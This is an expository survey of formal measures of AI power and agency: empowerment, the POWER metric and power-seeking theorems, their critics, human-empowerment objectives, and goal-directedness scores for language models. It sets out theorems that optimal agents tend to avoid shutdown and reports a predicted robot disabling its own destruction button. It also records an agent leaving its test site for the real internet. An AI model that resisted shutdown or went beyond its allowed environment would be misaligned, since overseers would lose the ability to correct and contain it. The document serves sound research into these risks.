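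The proof compares the best skill with the average of all skills. For any given skill, the agent can at least choose the better of that skill and the average, and the expected gain from this choice is proportional to the distance between their distributions. This distance is based on squared differences rather than KL divergence. A standard inequality then shows that the mutual information can be large only if these distances are large.

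The bound is one-sided and often loose. With the lamp, it guarantees an average reward of at least 0.18, but the true figure is 0.64. For an agent that can reach any one of 61 states with certainty, it guarantees at least 2.0, but the true figure is about 18. In simulations by Ji and colleagues, the bound likewise becomes looser as the number of targets grows and tighter as the agent's control improves.

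More empowerment doesn't always mean more reward either. In their counterexample, one state lets the agent reach either of two targets with certainty, which is 1 bit of empowerment. Another lets it aim at any of three targets and hit the chosen one 23 times in 30, which is 0.57 bits. Yet the average reward is 0.80 from the first state and 0.95 from the second.

Part of this gap arises because the rewards have variance 2 with two targets and 3 with three. If the variance is 1 in both cases, the first state is narrowly ahead, by 0.564 to 0.550, but a small change to the numbers restores the conclusion. An agent that hits the chosen one of three targets 80% of the time averages 0.592, and its empowerment is still only 0.66 bits.

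In continuous worlds the connection can fail completely. Suppose an agent can move to any of a million points within a millimetre of one another, and can tell them apart. It has about 20 bits of empowerment. But if the reward varies smoothly from place to place, all these points are worth nearly the same, so choosing among them gains the agent almost nothing. Adding more distinguishable points in the same space increases empowerment without limit and still gains the agent almost nothing. The finite theorem avoids this case because each state's reward is drawn independently, so even neighbouring states can have very different rewards.

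The same failure occurs in finite worlds if the rewards don't vary in the directions that the agent controls. Ji and colleagues construct worlds in which the agent can choose freely among any number of targets, but every target always gives the same reward as the others. Empowerment can then be arbitrarily large, even though being able to adapt gains the agent no reward. In general, their bound shrinks as the reward varies less in its least variable direction. They conclude that the old conjecture holds only in part, for finitely many states and rewards that favour none of them.

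### Empowerment of people and language models

Vivek Myers and colleagues derived a different reward bound in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). Their artificial assistant tries to help people by increasing their effective empowerment, for example by moving an obstacle out of the way. It doesn't have to guess their goals, which can do harm if the guess is wrong. The assistant did better than earlier methods on simple grids and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

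Over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the square of the person's average reward. The proof assumes that the person picks each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's value. It also assumes that the person could eventually reach every state, and that the possible rewards are spread evenly, so that no state is more likely to matter than another. This last assumption is the restrictive one, because real people care far more about some outcomes than others, and the counterexample with equally valuable targets shows how little empowerment can then help. There is also no matching upper bound, so an assistant that doubles a person's effective empowerment need not increase their reward.

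*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) uses this bound to motivate the hypothesis that effective empowerment tracks the general ability of agents built on language models. Such a measure would be convenient because it needs only records of what an agent did, not a list of tasks with correct answers. But text can describe the same situation in countless ways, so counting how often each observation follows each action doesn't work.

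Their method converts each observation and action into a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then trains a network to pick out the true later observation from among decoys taken from other records. One score uses the current observation alone, and a second also uses the action. The average difference between these scores is an estimate of how much the action reveals about later observations. Each score comes from a lower bound on mutual information, but the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound, so the estimate can be too high or too low. Song and colleagues checked the method on text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate the true values. The rank correlation between the estimated and true values ranged from 0.80 to 0.94.

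When they stopped prompting agents to reason step by step, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle, and performance fell too. They also compared four models, including GPT-4o and o3, on WebArena, a test of web browsing. The rank correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94 on three of the four kinds of website. The two were unrelated on the fourth, a shopping site, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than reaching the right page. Across all four, the correlation was only 0.39.

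Results on a customer-service test, τ-bench, were also mixed. Across three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, the overall correlation between empowerment and reward was 0.71. In the airline tasks, empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.74, and so did reward. In the retail tasks, where every model failed at least 93% of the time, empowerment fell with size. The smaller models made up invalid commands, which produced a variety of error messages that the method counted as influence. Similarly, on WebArena's copy of Reddit, one model scored well on empowerment while failing its tasks. It left the test site for the real internet in 40% of its attempts.

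These failures follow from the definition, because mutual information is just as high for useless effects as for useful ones. They matter less for detecting when an agent gains access to something. In another experiment, agents had to find an administrator's username and password on a hidden page before they could begin their tasks. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. The program was given no information about the importance of passwords, but it scored typing valid credentials at 0.268 bits on average and typing invalid ones at −0.094. The true value cannot be negative, so the second figure also gives an idea of the method's error.

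Song and colleagues also acknowledge that more options are not always better. In a salary negotiation, one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones.

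## POWER: average success over many possible goals

Empowerment measures how many different effects an agent can produce, regardless of their value. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) instead treats power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Its measure, POWER, is the average score of an agent that receives a goal at random and then pursues it as well as possible.

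A goal here is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state of the world. The agent collects the reward of whatever state it is in at each step, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes each step count γ times as much as the one before. Let V*(s) be the largest discounted total the agent can expect from state s under a given reward function, and R(s) the reward of s itself. Then

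POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)] over reward functions.

Subtracting R(s) removes the starting state's reward, which the agent gets whatever it does. The later steps have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per step. The unscaled total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose an agent chooses among N final states, all one step away, and stays forever in the one it picks. Each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The largest of N such numbers averages N/(N + 1), so POWER is 1/2 with one option, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three. In the running example, the agent can aim for a match or a mismatch and gets the result it aims for 90% of the time. The better result has an average reward of 2/3 and the worse one 1/3, so POWER is 0.9 × 2/3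 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.633.

The discount rate γ affects POWER when the agent can visit a good state but not stay there. Suppose the agent can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state from which it must return on the next step. POWER is close to 2/3 when γ is near 0, because only the next step counts and the agent can choose either state. POWER falls to about 7/12 when γ is near 1, because the agent can be in the neighbouring state only every other step.

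POWER also counts rewards along the way, which empowerment ignores. Turner and colleagues compare two worlds with equally many reachable states at every horizon. In the first, an early choice determines a later one, and in the second, the agent makes the two choices independently. Empowerment is the same in both, but with independent random rewards, POWER is higher in the second.

### Which goals, and which policies

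The choice of reward distribution can reverse the ranking of two positions by POWER. Suppose one final state always has a reward of 1 and all others have 0. A position that leads only to that state has the maximum POWER, while a position that offers a choice of three other final states has zero POWER.

Treating all outcomes alike doesn't remove the problem. Suppose one position, the reliable pair, lets an agent choose between two outcomes with certainty. Another, the unreliable trio, lets it aim at any of three other outcomes, hitting the chosen one 75% of the time and each of the other two 12.5% of the time. With uniform rewards, the pair has a POWER of 0.667 and the trio 0.656. Now suppose that each outcome has a 1% chance of being a jackpot worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing. The trio then has the higher POWER, 0.0223 compared with 0.0199 for the pair, because having a third outcome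 that could be a jackpot matters more than reliably getting the chosen one.

POWER also assumes that the agent finds the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but a player who can't tell which policy that is has little real power to win. They therefore offer a version that still averages over reward functions but scores the agent on each one by the best policy it knows about. In their example, obvious actions lead from a left-hand state to two final states. A right-hand state leads to three, but two of these each require one particular action out of 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. With uniform rewards and γ near 1, an agent that knew every action would have more POWER on the right, 3/4 against 2/3. An agent that hadn't found the two rare actions would have only 1/2 there, so it would gain power by going left.

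### Why most goals favour the side with more options

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some means, such as survival and resources, help with almost any goal, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Turner and colleagues proved part of this argument as a theorem. Suppose an agent can go left to one final state or right to any of three.

1. Find a symmetry. Swapping the left-hand final state with one of the right-hand ones turns the option on the left into an option on the right. The right side therefore contains a copy of the left.
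2. Permute the rewards. If going left is strictly best under some reward function, swapping the rewards of the same two states puts the highest reward on the right, which makes going right strictly best.
3. Count. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so every one that favours left has its own partner that favours right. Among all the rearrangements of a given set of rewards, known as its orbit, at least as many favour right as favour left.

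Four different rewards can be arranged in 24 ways. The highest reward is on the right in 18 of them, so going right is optimal for 3/4 of the arrangements. The probability that going right is optimal is also 3/4 if the rewards are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution. The theorem guarantees only that going right is optimal for at least half of the arrangements, because its proof uses a single swap.

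The general theorem compares sets of long-run behaviours, such as staying in one state or going round a cycle, for agents that maximize their long-run average reward. If one set contains a copy of another, most rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set, provided that neither set shares states with the remaining behaviours. Shutdown is a single state that the agent cannot leave. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown where several alternatives exist.

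The symmetry has to be exact, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness in an environment can make this requirement hard to satisfy. The count also weights every rearrangement equally, but a developer who sets out to write a reward function that favours shutdown isn't picking from the orbit at random.

A parallel theorem shows that positions with more options have more POWER under most rearrangements of a reward distribution. But an action that leads to more POWER isn't always optimal for most goals. In one example, going north leads to a position with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east to one with 2/3. Yet north is optimal for only a third of goals, because for the rest it is a detour. This can happen because POWER averages how much the agent can gain, while counting the goals for which an action is optimal ignores the size of the gain.

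### Decision-makers that can be retargeted

Trained systems are rarely optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) covers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if every setting that favours the first set can be rearranged to favour the second. Suppose that n different rearrangements each do this for every such setting, and that no two of them ever produce the same new setting, even from different starting settings. Then every orbit, meaning all the rearrangements of one setting, contains at least n times as many settings that favour the second set as settings that favour the first.

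For example, a player in the video game Pac-Man might be able to either run into a ghost and die, or survive and eat a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Dying is best in two of them and surviving is best in four, twice as many, so n = 2. The procedure doesn't have to maximize anything. A program that takes a number from 1 to 6 and dies only on a 1 is retargetable with n = 5, but one that always dies is not retargetable.

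A program that ignores its setting and picks one of the three outcomes at random also satisfies the theorem, since it survives two times in three. The theorem is therefore about proportions of settings, and a system can satisfy it without having a goal. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will let developers steer systems towards more kinds of outcome, which would make the methods more retargetable and the tendencies they produce stronger.

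In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extended the argument to trained agents. They assumed that an agent learns a goal chosen at random from all those that fit the rewards it received in training. Under further simplifying assumptions, they proved that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. In an online discussion, Elstner accepted that Turner's earlier theorems concern a collection of possible agents rather than any one agent, but thought that Krakovna's work bears more directly on particular agents. Her result with Kramár still depends heavily on the assumption that training selects among the compatible goals at random.

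### Applying the five questions

The task behind POWER is to receive a random goal and do as well as possible, which is easy to state without mentioning POWER. But the task involves no count of any resource. POWER is defined as the best possible average score on this task, so there is nothing left to prove with an achievability result or a converse. The symmetry theorems limit which way optimal policies tend to go, but they don't depend on the definition of POWER. They also don't show that a position with a POWER of 3/4 makes something possible that a position with 1/2 rules out.

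In one special case, POWER agrees, up to a constant, with a quantity that has a coding theorem, the logarithm of the number of options N. This happens when the options' rewards are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value below x is e^(−e^(−x)). The probability that all N rewards are below x is the Nth power of this expression, e^(−e^(−(x − ln N))), which is the same distribution shifted up by ln N. A single Gumbel reward averages about 0.577, so the best of N averages about ln N + 0.577.

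Turner and colleagues define POWER only for bounded rewards. Gumbel rewards are unbounded, but the average over them is still finite. With Gumbel rewards, if an agent can reach any of N final states with certainty, its POWER equals its empowerment in nats plus a constant, so each doubling of N adds 0.693. With uniform rewards, POWER also rises with N, but each doubling adds less than the one before. Going from one option to two adds 0.167, and going from two to four adds 0.133.

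The two measures no longer agree when control is imperfect. In the running example with Gumbel rewards, the agent gains 0.8 × ln 2 over having no control, which is equivalent to 0.8 bits, while its empowerment is 0.531 bits. The measures can also rank agents differently, as they did with normally distributed rewards. An agent that can choose between two outcomes with certainty scores 1 bit on both measures. An agent that gets its chosen one of three outcomes 80% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time, has less empowerment (0.66 bits) but a larger gain (1.11 bits).

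### Flexibility and freedom in economics

Economists had studied a similar average long before. In 1979 David Kreps considered a person who chooses a menu now and a dish later. He assumed that the person can rank all menus and never prefers a menu to a longer one that includes it. He also assumed that if adding fish to a menu makes no difference, adding fish to a longer version of that menu makes no difference either. Kreps proved that such a person ranks menus as if they were unsure of their future tastes and expected to pick the best dish once they knew them. The value of a menu is the utility of its best dish, averaged over the possible tastes.

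This has the form of POWER, with tastes in place of reward functions. Like the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, it starts from choices that an observer could check. But choices among menus can't determine the probability distribution that POWER requires, because doubling all the utilities under one taste has the same effect as doubling that taste's probability.

In 1990 Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu ranked sets of options by the freedom they offer, using three axioms: (1) all sets with a single option offer equal freedom; (2) two options offer more freedom than one of them alone; and (3) adding an option that is in neither set to both doesn't change how they rank. By the first axiom, {train} and {red car} offer equal freedom, so by the third, {train, blue car} and {red car, blue car} do too. Repeating such steps shows that all sets of the same size offer equal freedom and that larger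 sets offer more.

This approach ignores how similar the options are. As Pattanaik and Xu recognized, a choice between a train and a blue car seems to offer more freedom than a choice between a red car and a blue one. POWER with independent rewards has the same problem, because it treats the rewards for the two cars as unrelated. Giving the cars nearly equal rewards under every goal would fix this, but someone would have to decide which outcomes are alike.

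### What critics say the theorems leave out

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, summarizes Thorstad as arguing that the theorems don't show what they purport to and don't strongly support fears of an AI catastrophe. Tarsney adds that the theorems make fairly specific assumptions about goals and environments. For instance, Turner and colleagues assume that an agent maximizes a sum or average of step-by-step rewards, whereas Bostrom's claim was about nearly any goal in nearly any situation.

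Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that an agent with random desires would be biased towards keeping its present desires, as Bostrom expected, but also towards choices that leave less to chance. Suppose an agent can have outcome A, outcome B, or a coin toss between C and D, all with independent uniform rewards. The toss is best only 29% of the time, while A and B are each best 35% of the time, because the average of two rewards is less likely to be extreme than a single reward. Seeking power often involves taking chances, so this bias can cancel the advantage a powerful position gets from offering more plans.

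Gallow also warns that power is trivially useful under some definitions, such as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs. Tarsney replies that elementary results can still be informative, and proves several about agents with random utility functions, where no outcome is more likely than another to be valuable.

One result concerns an agent that keeps all its present options and gains some new ones. Suppose the agent can have either A alone or A, B and C. It strictly prefers the larger set if B or C is its favourite, which happens two thirds of the time. Otherwise it is indifferent and tosses a coin, so it picks the larger set with probability 5/6. A stronger result applies when the agent's control expands in every direction. In the running example, an agent that can set the chance of a match anywhere from 10% to 90% might have that range widened to 5% to 95%.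 Every agent that isn't indifferent between a match and a miss wants this improvement and would run some risk to get it. If a match is worth 1 and a miss 0, the agent would accept up to a 5.3% chance of a certain miss.

Tarsney also proves that no such notion of power ranks every pair of options. For example, more random agents prefer the unreliable trio to the reliable pair if jackpots are rare, but more prefer the pair if nearly all outcomes are equally good and 1% are worthless. Knowing which position is more powerful therefore can't help predict an agent's choice here without some knowledge of its goals. Tarsney argues that predictions are safer for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which would let them bring about almost anything.

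*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that showing power to be useful for a goal doesn't show that an agent will pursue power. Agents have several goals and may refuse to sacrifice the others for it. Tarsney's framework already accounts for this, because the utility function covers everything the agent cares about. But a random utility function is no more likely to penalise harming people than to reward it. If developers manage to make an agent averse to harming people, the theorems about random goals no longer describe that agent. Tarsney leaves open how hard this would be.

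### Measuring the power of people

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, want AI systems to preserve and increase people's power without guessing their actual goals. They define a person's power as

W = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals, of (probability of achieving the goal)^ζ.

If a person can achieve any one of k goals with certainty, W is log₂ k bits. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which penalizes unreliable control. With ζ = 2, W is 1 bit for a choice between two certain outcomes and 0 for a choice between two coin tosses with four possible outcomes in all. In the running example, W is log₂(0.81 + 0.81) = 0.696 bits. If the agent had no influence and each result occurred half the time, W would be −1 bit.

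Unlike empowerment, W takes people's mistakes into account. Heitzig and Potham model a person who picks each option with a probability that rises exponentially with its value. If the person is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any other, and ζ = 2, power is highest with 19 options, at 2.4 bits. With 100 options, the person would pick the one they want only 17% of the time, and power would drop to 1.5 bits. In a small simulated grid, a robot trained to increase a person's power learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of the way in all five training runs. Heitzig and Potham also predict that such a robot would usually disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help.

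The 2025 paper calls its approach partially axiomatic and its use of the logarithm somewhat arbitrary. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives the formula from seven axioms. One requires that multiplying every chance of success by the same factor leave comparisons unchanged, which leads to the exponent. Another requires power to add up across two unrelated situations. The numbers of achievable goals multiply when the situations are combined, so this axiom leads to the logarithm.

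The axioms require ζ to be greater than 1 but don't fix its value, and the choice can change a ranking. The reliable pair has 1 bit whatever ζ is. The unreliable trio has log₂(3 × 0.75^ζ), which is more than 1 bit if ζ is below 1.41 and less if ζ is above 1.41. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2, partly because the scale for k goals then runs symmetrically from −log₂ k to log₂ k.

A task could justify that choice better than symmetry does. If the person is given one of the k goals at random and must succeed in two independent attempts at it, the chance of success is the average of the squared probabilities. With ζ = 2, W is therefore log₂ k plus the base-2 logarithm of this chance, which in the running example is 1 + log₂ 0.81 = 0.696 bits. If the person had to succeed in only a single attempt, ζ would be 1 and the trio would rank above the pair.

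## Goal-directedness as predictability from a goal

Empowerment and POWER depend on what an agent could do, whereas a measure of goal-directedness has to start from what it actually does. Several recent proposals draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Dennett called predicting a system from its supposed beliefs and desires the intentional stance. For example, assuming that a chess computer wants to win helps us predict its moves. It helps much less to assume that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, because that doesn't explain the shape of the stone's path.

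*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which takes four steps to calculate.

1. Choose a utility function that the system might be maximizing.
2. For each expected utility that some policy can achieve, find the policy that achieves it while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. This policy assumes nothing about the system except how well it does. Together, these maximum-entropy policies form a family that runs from the worst performance to the best.
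3. Find the member of the family that best predicts the system's choices, meaning the one that gives them the highest average log probability.
4. Subtract the average log probability that uniform guessing gives the same choices.

In the running example, let a match have utility 1 and a miss 0. Each policy in the family matches the state with some fixed probability, and the one that best predicts the agent matches it 90% of the time. That policy gives the agent's choices an average log probability of −0.469 bits, compared with −1 bit for guessing, so MEG is 0.531 bits. Ten independent choices give 5.31 bits, which means that a record of nine matches and one miss is about 2^5.31 ≈ 40 times as probable under this policy as under guessing.

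MEG equals the mutual information between state and action in this example, but not in general. When the state is 1 nine times in ten, the mutual information falls to 0.211 bits, while MEG stays at 0.531. An agent that always chooses 1 in that case has the same MEG, even though its actions carry no information about the state.

### Properties, computation and a windy cliff

MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling or shifting the utilities doesn't change MEG. MEG is zero if the system chooses uniformly at random or if its actions cannot affect the utility. It is highest when the system always makes the uniquely best choice, and this maximum is the sum of log₂(number of options) over all its decisions.

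An agent that always makes the uniquely worst choice also gets the maximum score, because its behaviour is just as predictable. An agent that fails to match 90% of the time therefore has 0.531 bits of MEG with respect to matching. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative for anything that does worse than chance, but leave it unsigned for simplicity.

When the utility function is unknown, their method takes the highest score over a class of utility functions. For this version, they prove that if a system can influence a later outcome only through an earlier one, it is at least as goal-directed towards the earlier outcome as towards the later one. An observer can therefore find evidence of a goal without waiting for the final outcome.

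Computing MEG requires adjusting only one number, β. For a single decision, the maximum-entropy policy gives each option a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the option's expected utility and β measures how strongly utility guides the choice. At β = 0, all options are equally likely. Raising β improves the policy's predictions when its expected utility is lower than the real agent's, and lowering β improves them when it is higher. The best β therefore makes the two expected utilities equal, which in the running example happens at β = ln 9 ≈ 2.20. For a series of decisions, an algorithm works backwards from the last one, including the value of later choices in u.

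In a given problem with a known utility function, MEG therefore depends on an agent's behaviour only through its expected utility, which MEG converts into an amount of evidence that the agent isn't choosing at random.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the method in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it an extra square towards the edge. In one experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the best policy for each size in nats, using both the true reward and a neural network trained to find the reward function that best explained the policy.

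| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that MEG for the true reward falls as the task gets easier, because more policies then do well by accident. However, the score rises slightly at the last step. The other score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for those squares alone explains its path better than the true reward does. With one goal square, the search found a score of 34.3, although the true reward gives 37.8. This shows that the search can miss the best function, so its results are only lower bounds.

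In the other experiment, policies acted randomly some of the time. With 10% random actions, MEG was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best reward found. With 70%, the values were 0.003 and 0.10.

### Compressing a record of choices

The natural task for MEG is to record an agent's choices in as few binary digits as possible, for a reader who already has the list of states. A plain record of ten binary choices takes ten digits. MEG is the average number of digits that a code built from the goal model saves compared with the plain record. In Wentworth's code for utilities, anyone could choose the scale, but here the agent's record determines the scale, β.

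Arithmetic coding achieves the saving. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and narrows it for each choice, keeping the bottom nine tenths for a match and the top tenth for a miss. After one match the interval runs from 0 to 0.9, and after two it runs from 0 to 0.81. After nine matches and one miss, in any order, it is 0.0387 wide. The encoder then writes a binary fraction that identifies the interval. For the whole record, this takes at most two digits more than log₂(1/0.0387) = 4.69. The encoder must also send the utility function and β, and MEG doesn't count the digits this takes.

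The converse is much weaker. No model in the family saves more bits than MEG, but only because MEG is defined as the family's best score. Codes from outside the family can save more. If the state is 1 nine times in ten and the agent always chooses 1, the goal model saves 0.531 bits per choice, while a code that always expects a 1 saves the whole bit without assuming any goal. Even in the running example, a code that expects the action to copy the state 90% of the time is identical to the goal code, so a saving of 5.31 bits doesn't show that assuming a goal was necessary.

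MEG does have a proper converse for a narrower task, at least when each choice is separate. Suppose the encoder is given only the utility function and the agent's expected utility, and must guarantee a short record however the agent behaves otherwise. The goal code uses 0.152 digits for a match and 3.32 for a miss, so it averages 0.469 digits for every agent that is right 90% of the time, whatever pattern its mistakes follow. One such agent makes its mistakes at random, and by the source coding theorem no code can average fewer digits for that agent. MEG is therefore the largest saving that knowing an agent's expected utility can guarantee.

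This result follows from a standard property of maximum-entropy distributions, and MacDermott and colleagues do not claim it. It matches MEG to a task, but the task concerns the value of knowing how well an agent does by some standard, which need not be the agent's goal.

When choices are separate, MEG also equals the luck exponent for a default that guesses, so it measures how unlikely guessing is to match the agent's performance.

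### A thermostat, a lookup table and a doctor

Suppose a thermostat always turns the heater on when a room is too cold and off when it is too warm. Each choice is the single best one for keeping the room comfortable, so the thermostat scores 1 bit per choice, the maximum for two options, or 1,000 bits over 1,000 readings. The rule "on below 20 degrees" also saves 1,000 binary digits in recording its choices, so the goal adds nothing to the prediction.

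A lookup table that lists the best move in every chess position has the same MEG as a program that finds those moves by searching ahead, because MEG depends only on behaviour. Here the goal is useful for prediction, because the table is too long for anyone to write out, while the rules of chess and the goal of winning fit on a few pages. MEG doesn't count the length of the description that the goal replaces, so it treats the table and the thermostat alike.

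A doctor who makes one correct decision about whether to operate can score at most 1 bit, however much knowledge the decision required, while the thermostat scores more after two readings. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal, and accept that larger decision problems provide more opportunities to observe it. The total therefore doesn't measure how sophisticated or determined an agent is.

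MEG also depends on the number of options. Suppose the agent in the running example has four buttons, only one of which matches the state, and it still matches 90% of the time, picking each of the other three equally often when it errs. Random guessing now succeeds only a quarter of the time, and MEG rises from 0.531 to 1.37 bits.

The score also depends on which outcomes the utility function may cover. If it can reward the actions themselves, every deterministic policy has the maximum MEG, since some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very informative. But if a system pursues something that nobody thought to include, its score will be misleadingly low.

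### Weighing a goal against a mechanism

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already compared goal models with a stronger alternative than guessing, a model of the system as a device that reacts to its inputs. They ask whether the system's behaviour is more probable under this model or under a model of an agent pursuing a goal. They give each hypothesis a prior probability of one half and update the odds with Bayes' rule. The logarithm of the resulting odds in favour of an agent equals the length of the behaviour record when coded with the device model minus its length when coded with the agent model.

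The test system was a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device model predicts each move from the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it. In the agent model, the triangle heads for one of the balloons by the shortest path, with occasional mistakes. The table gives the code lengths in nats.

| Behaviour | Device code | Agent code |
|---|---|---|
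| Circling for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The shorter code indicates a device in the first case and an agent in the second and third. The indirect route still counts as agent-like because the balloon was hard to reach, so a device would have been unlikely to get there. For random movement, plain guessing would take 138.6 nats, less than either model. But the method compares only the device and the agent, so it gives the device a probability of 92%. MEG for the same movement would be close to zero.

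The result also depends on what each model allows. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another. The device code took 64.5 nats. An agent model with a fixed goal took 92.1, but one that allowed the goal to change took 30.3.

The same formulas apply to the running example. Suppose the state is 0 in five cases and 1 in five, and the agent matches it in nine of the ten. The odds are then 1.6 to 1 in favour of an agent. With 1,000 cases, the same match rate and the errors split evenly between the two states, the odds rise to about 21 to 1. The agent model is favoured because it has only one error rate to fit, while the device model has a separate rate for each state. A device model that copies the state with a single error rate would predict the choices just as well as the agent model.

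Orseau and colleagues also consider a device model that includes every possible computer program. One of these programs takes any goal and computes how to pursue it. Describing an agent as a device is therefore longer than describing it by its goal by at most the length of that program. This puts a fixed upper limit on the evidence for an agent, however long the record. To weaken this effect, they suggest penalizing programs that take a long time to run.

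Both code lengths are real, and the difference between them is exact. But nobody has proved that this difference is the limit on anything, because it depends on which devices and goals the observer includes and on their prior probabilities. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this dependence in their subtitle, *A Relative Definition of Agency*. They describe the thermostat as a borderline case because its rule and its goal take about equally long to state.

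### Would the system adapt?

A rock that happens to block a pipe may stop the water as well as any rock could, but it has no goal. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that a measure based on compression may count this kind of accident as agency, because it depends only on what a system actually does. They add that compression cannot help when there are very few possible behaviours, since each already has a very short description.

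They propose instead to change the consequences of a system's actions and see whether its policy changes. In their example, a mouse on an icy grid chooses between left and right, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the experimenter puts the cheese mostly on the left instead, and the mouse can learn of the change, it starts going left. The rock fails this test because it would not change its shape if the pipe were wider.

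In the running example, a person and a wire might each match the state 90% of the time, so each has 0.531 bits of MEG. Suppose mismatches are now rewarded and both have a chance to adapt. The person would start choosing the opposite action, but the wire would keep copying the state.

An existing thermostat fails the test because it would not adapt if its heater started cooling the room. The thermostat together with its designers passes, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the process of training an AI system by reward as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, which no longer adapts.

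They give algorithms that identify decisions and goals from such experiments, and prove the algorithms correct under stated assumptions. The algorithms give only yes-or-no answers, so they provide no quantity that could be a limit on how well a task can be done. MacDermott and colleagues add that the answer depends on which variables the experimenter labels as mechanisms, and that the same causal model can be written with or without those labels. But they concede that MEG describes behaviour only in the situations observed, and that testing a system under changed conditions might distinguish its true goals from coincidental ones.

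### Measuring language models

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by defining goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

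A score of 1 means that the model does as well as its abilities allow, even if it doesn't solve the task. Suppose the agent in the running example takes one reading from a 90% sensor. Its score is 1 if it can take only one. If it is able to take three independent readings and follow the majority, which would make it right 97.2% of the time, its score for taking just one is 0.4/0.472 = 0.85.

Everitt and colleagues gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tasks with three to five simulated blocks. In one task, a model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. Other tasks asked for two towers as equal in height as possible, sometimes with random interference and distracting text.

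To estimate a model's abilities, the researchers tested it separately on each part of a task, such as finding the height of a single block. They then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed every part as well as it had in isolation.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and proceeded without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1. The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness across tasks, and this order differed from their ranking by performance. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed well below its ability.

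These results are from March and April 2025. The researchers could not systematically test the reasoning models of that time, which often invented the environment's replies. The method assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. If a model holds back on the small tasks too, its estimated abilities will be too low and its score too high. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal from its training, such as finishing quickly.

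*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) likewise warns that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the lack of a goal. It finds that an agent's behaviour was robust to changes that left a task equally difficult, but sensitive to irrelevant cues that resembled goals. It also checks whether information about the goal can be read from the model's internal activity.

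Everitt and colleagues define their score relative to a task, as the share of the possible improvement over chance that a model achieves. The score is not a measure of bits, and no theorem adds to its meaning.

### What competence at many goals reveals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve enough different goals must make choices that reveal how its environment works.

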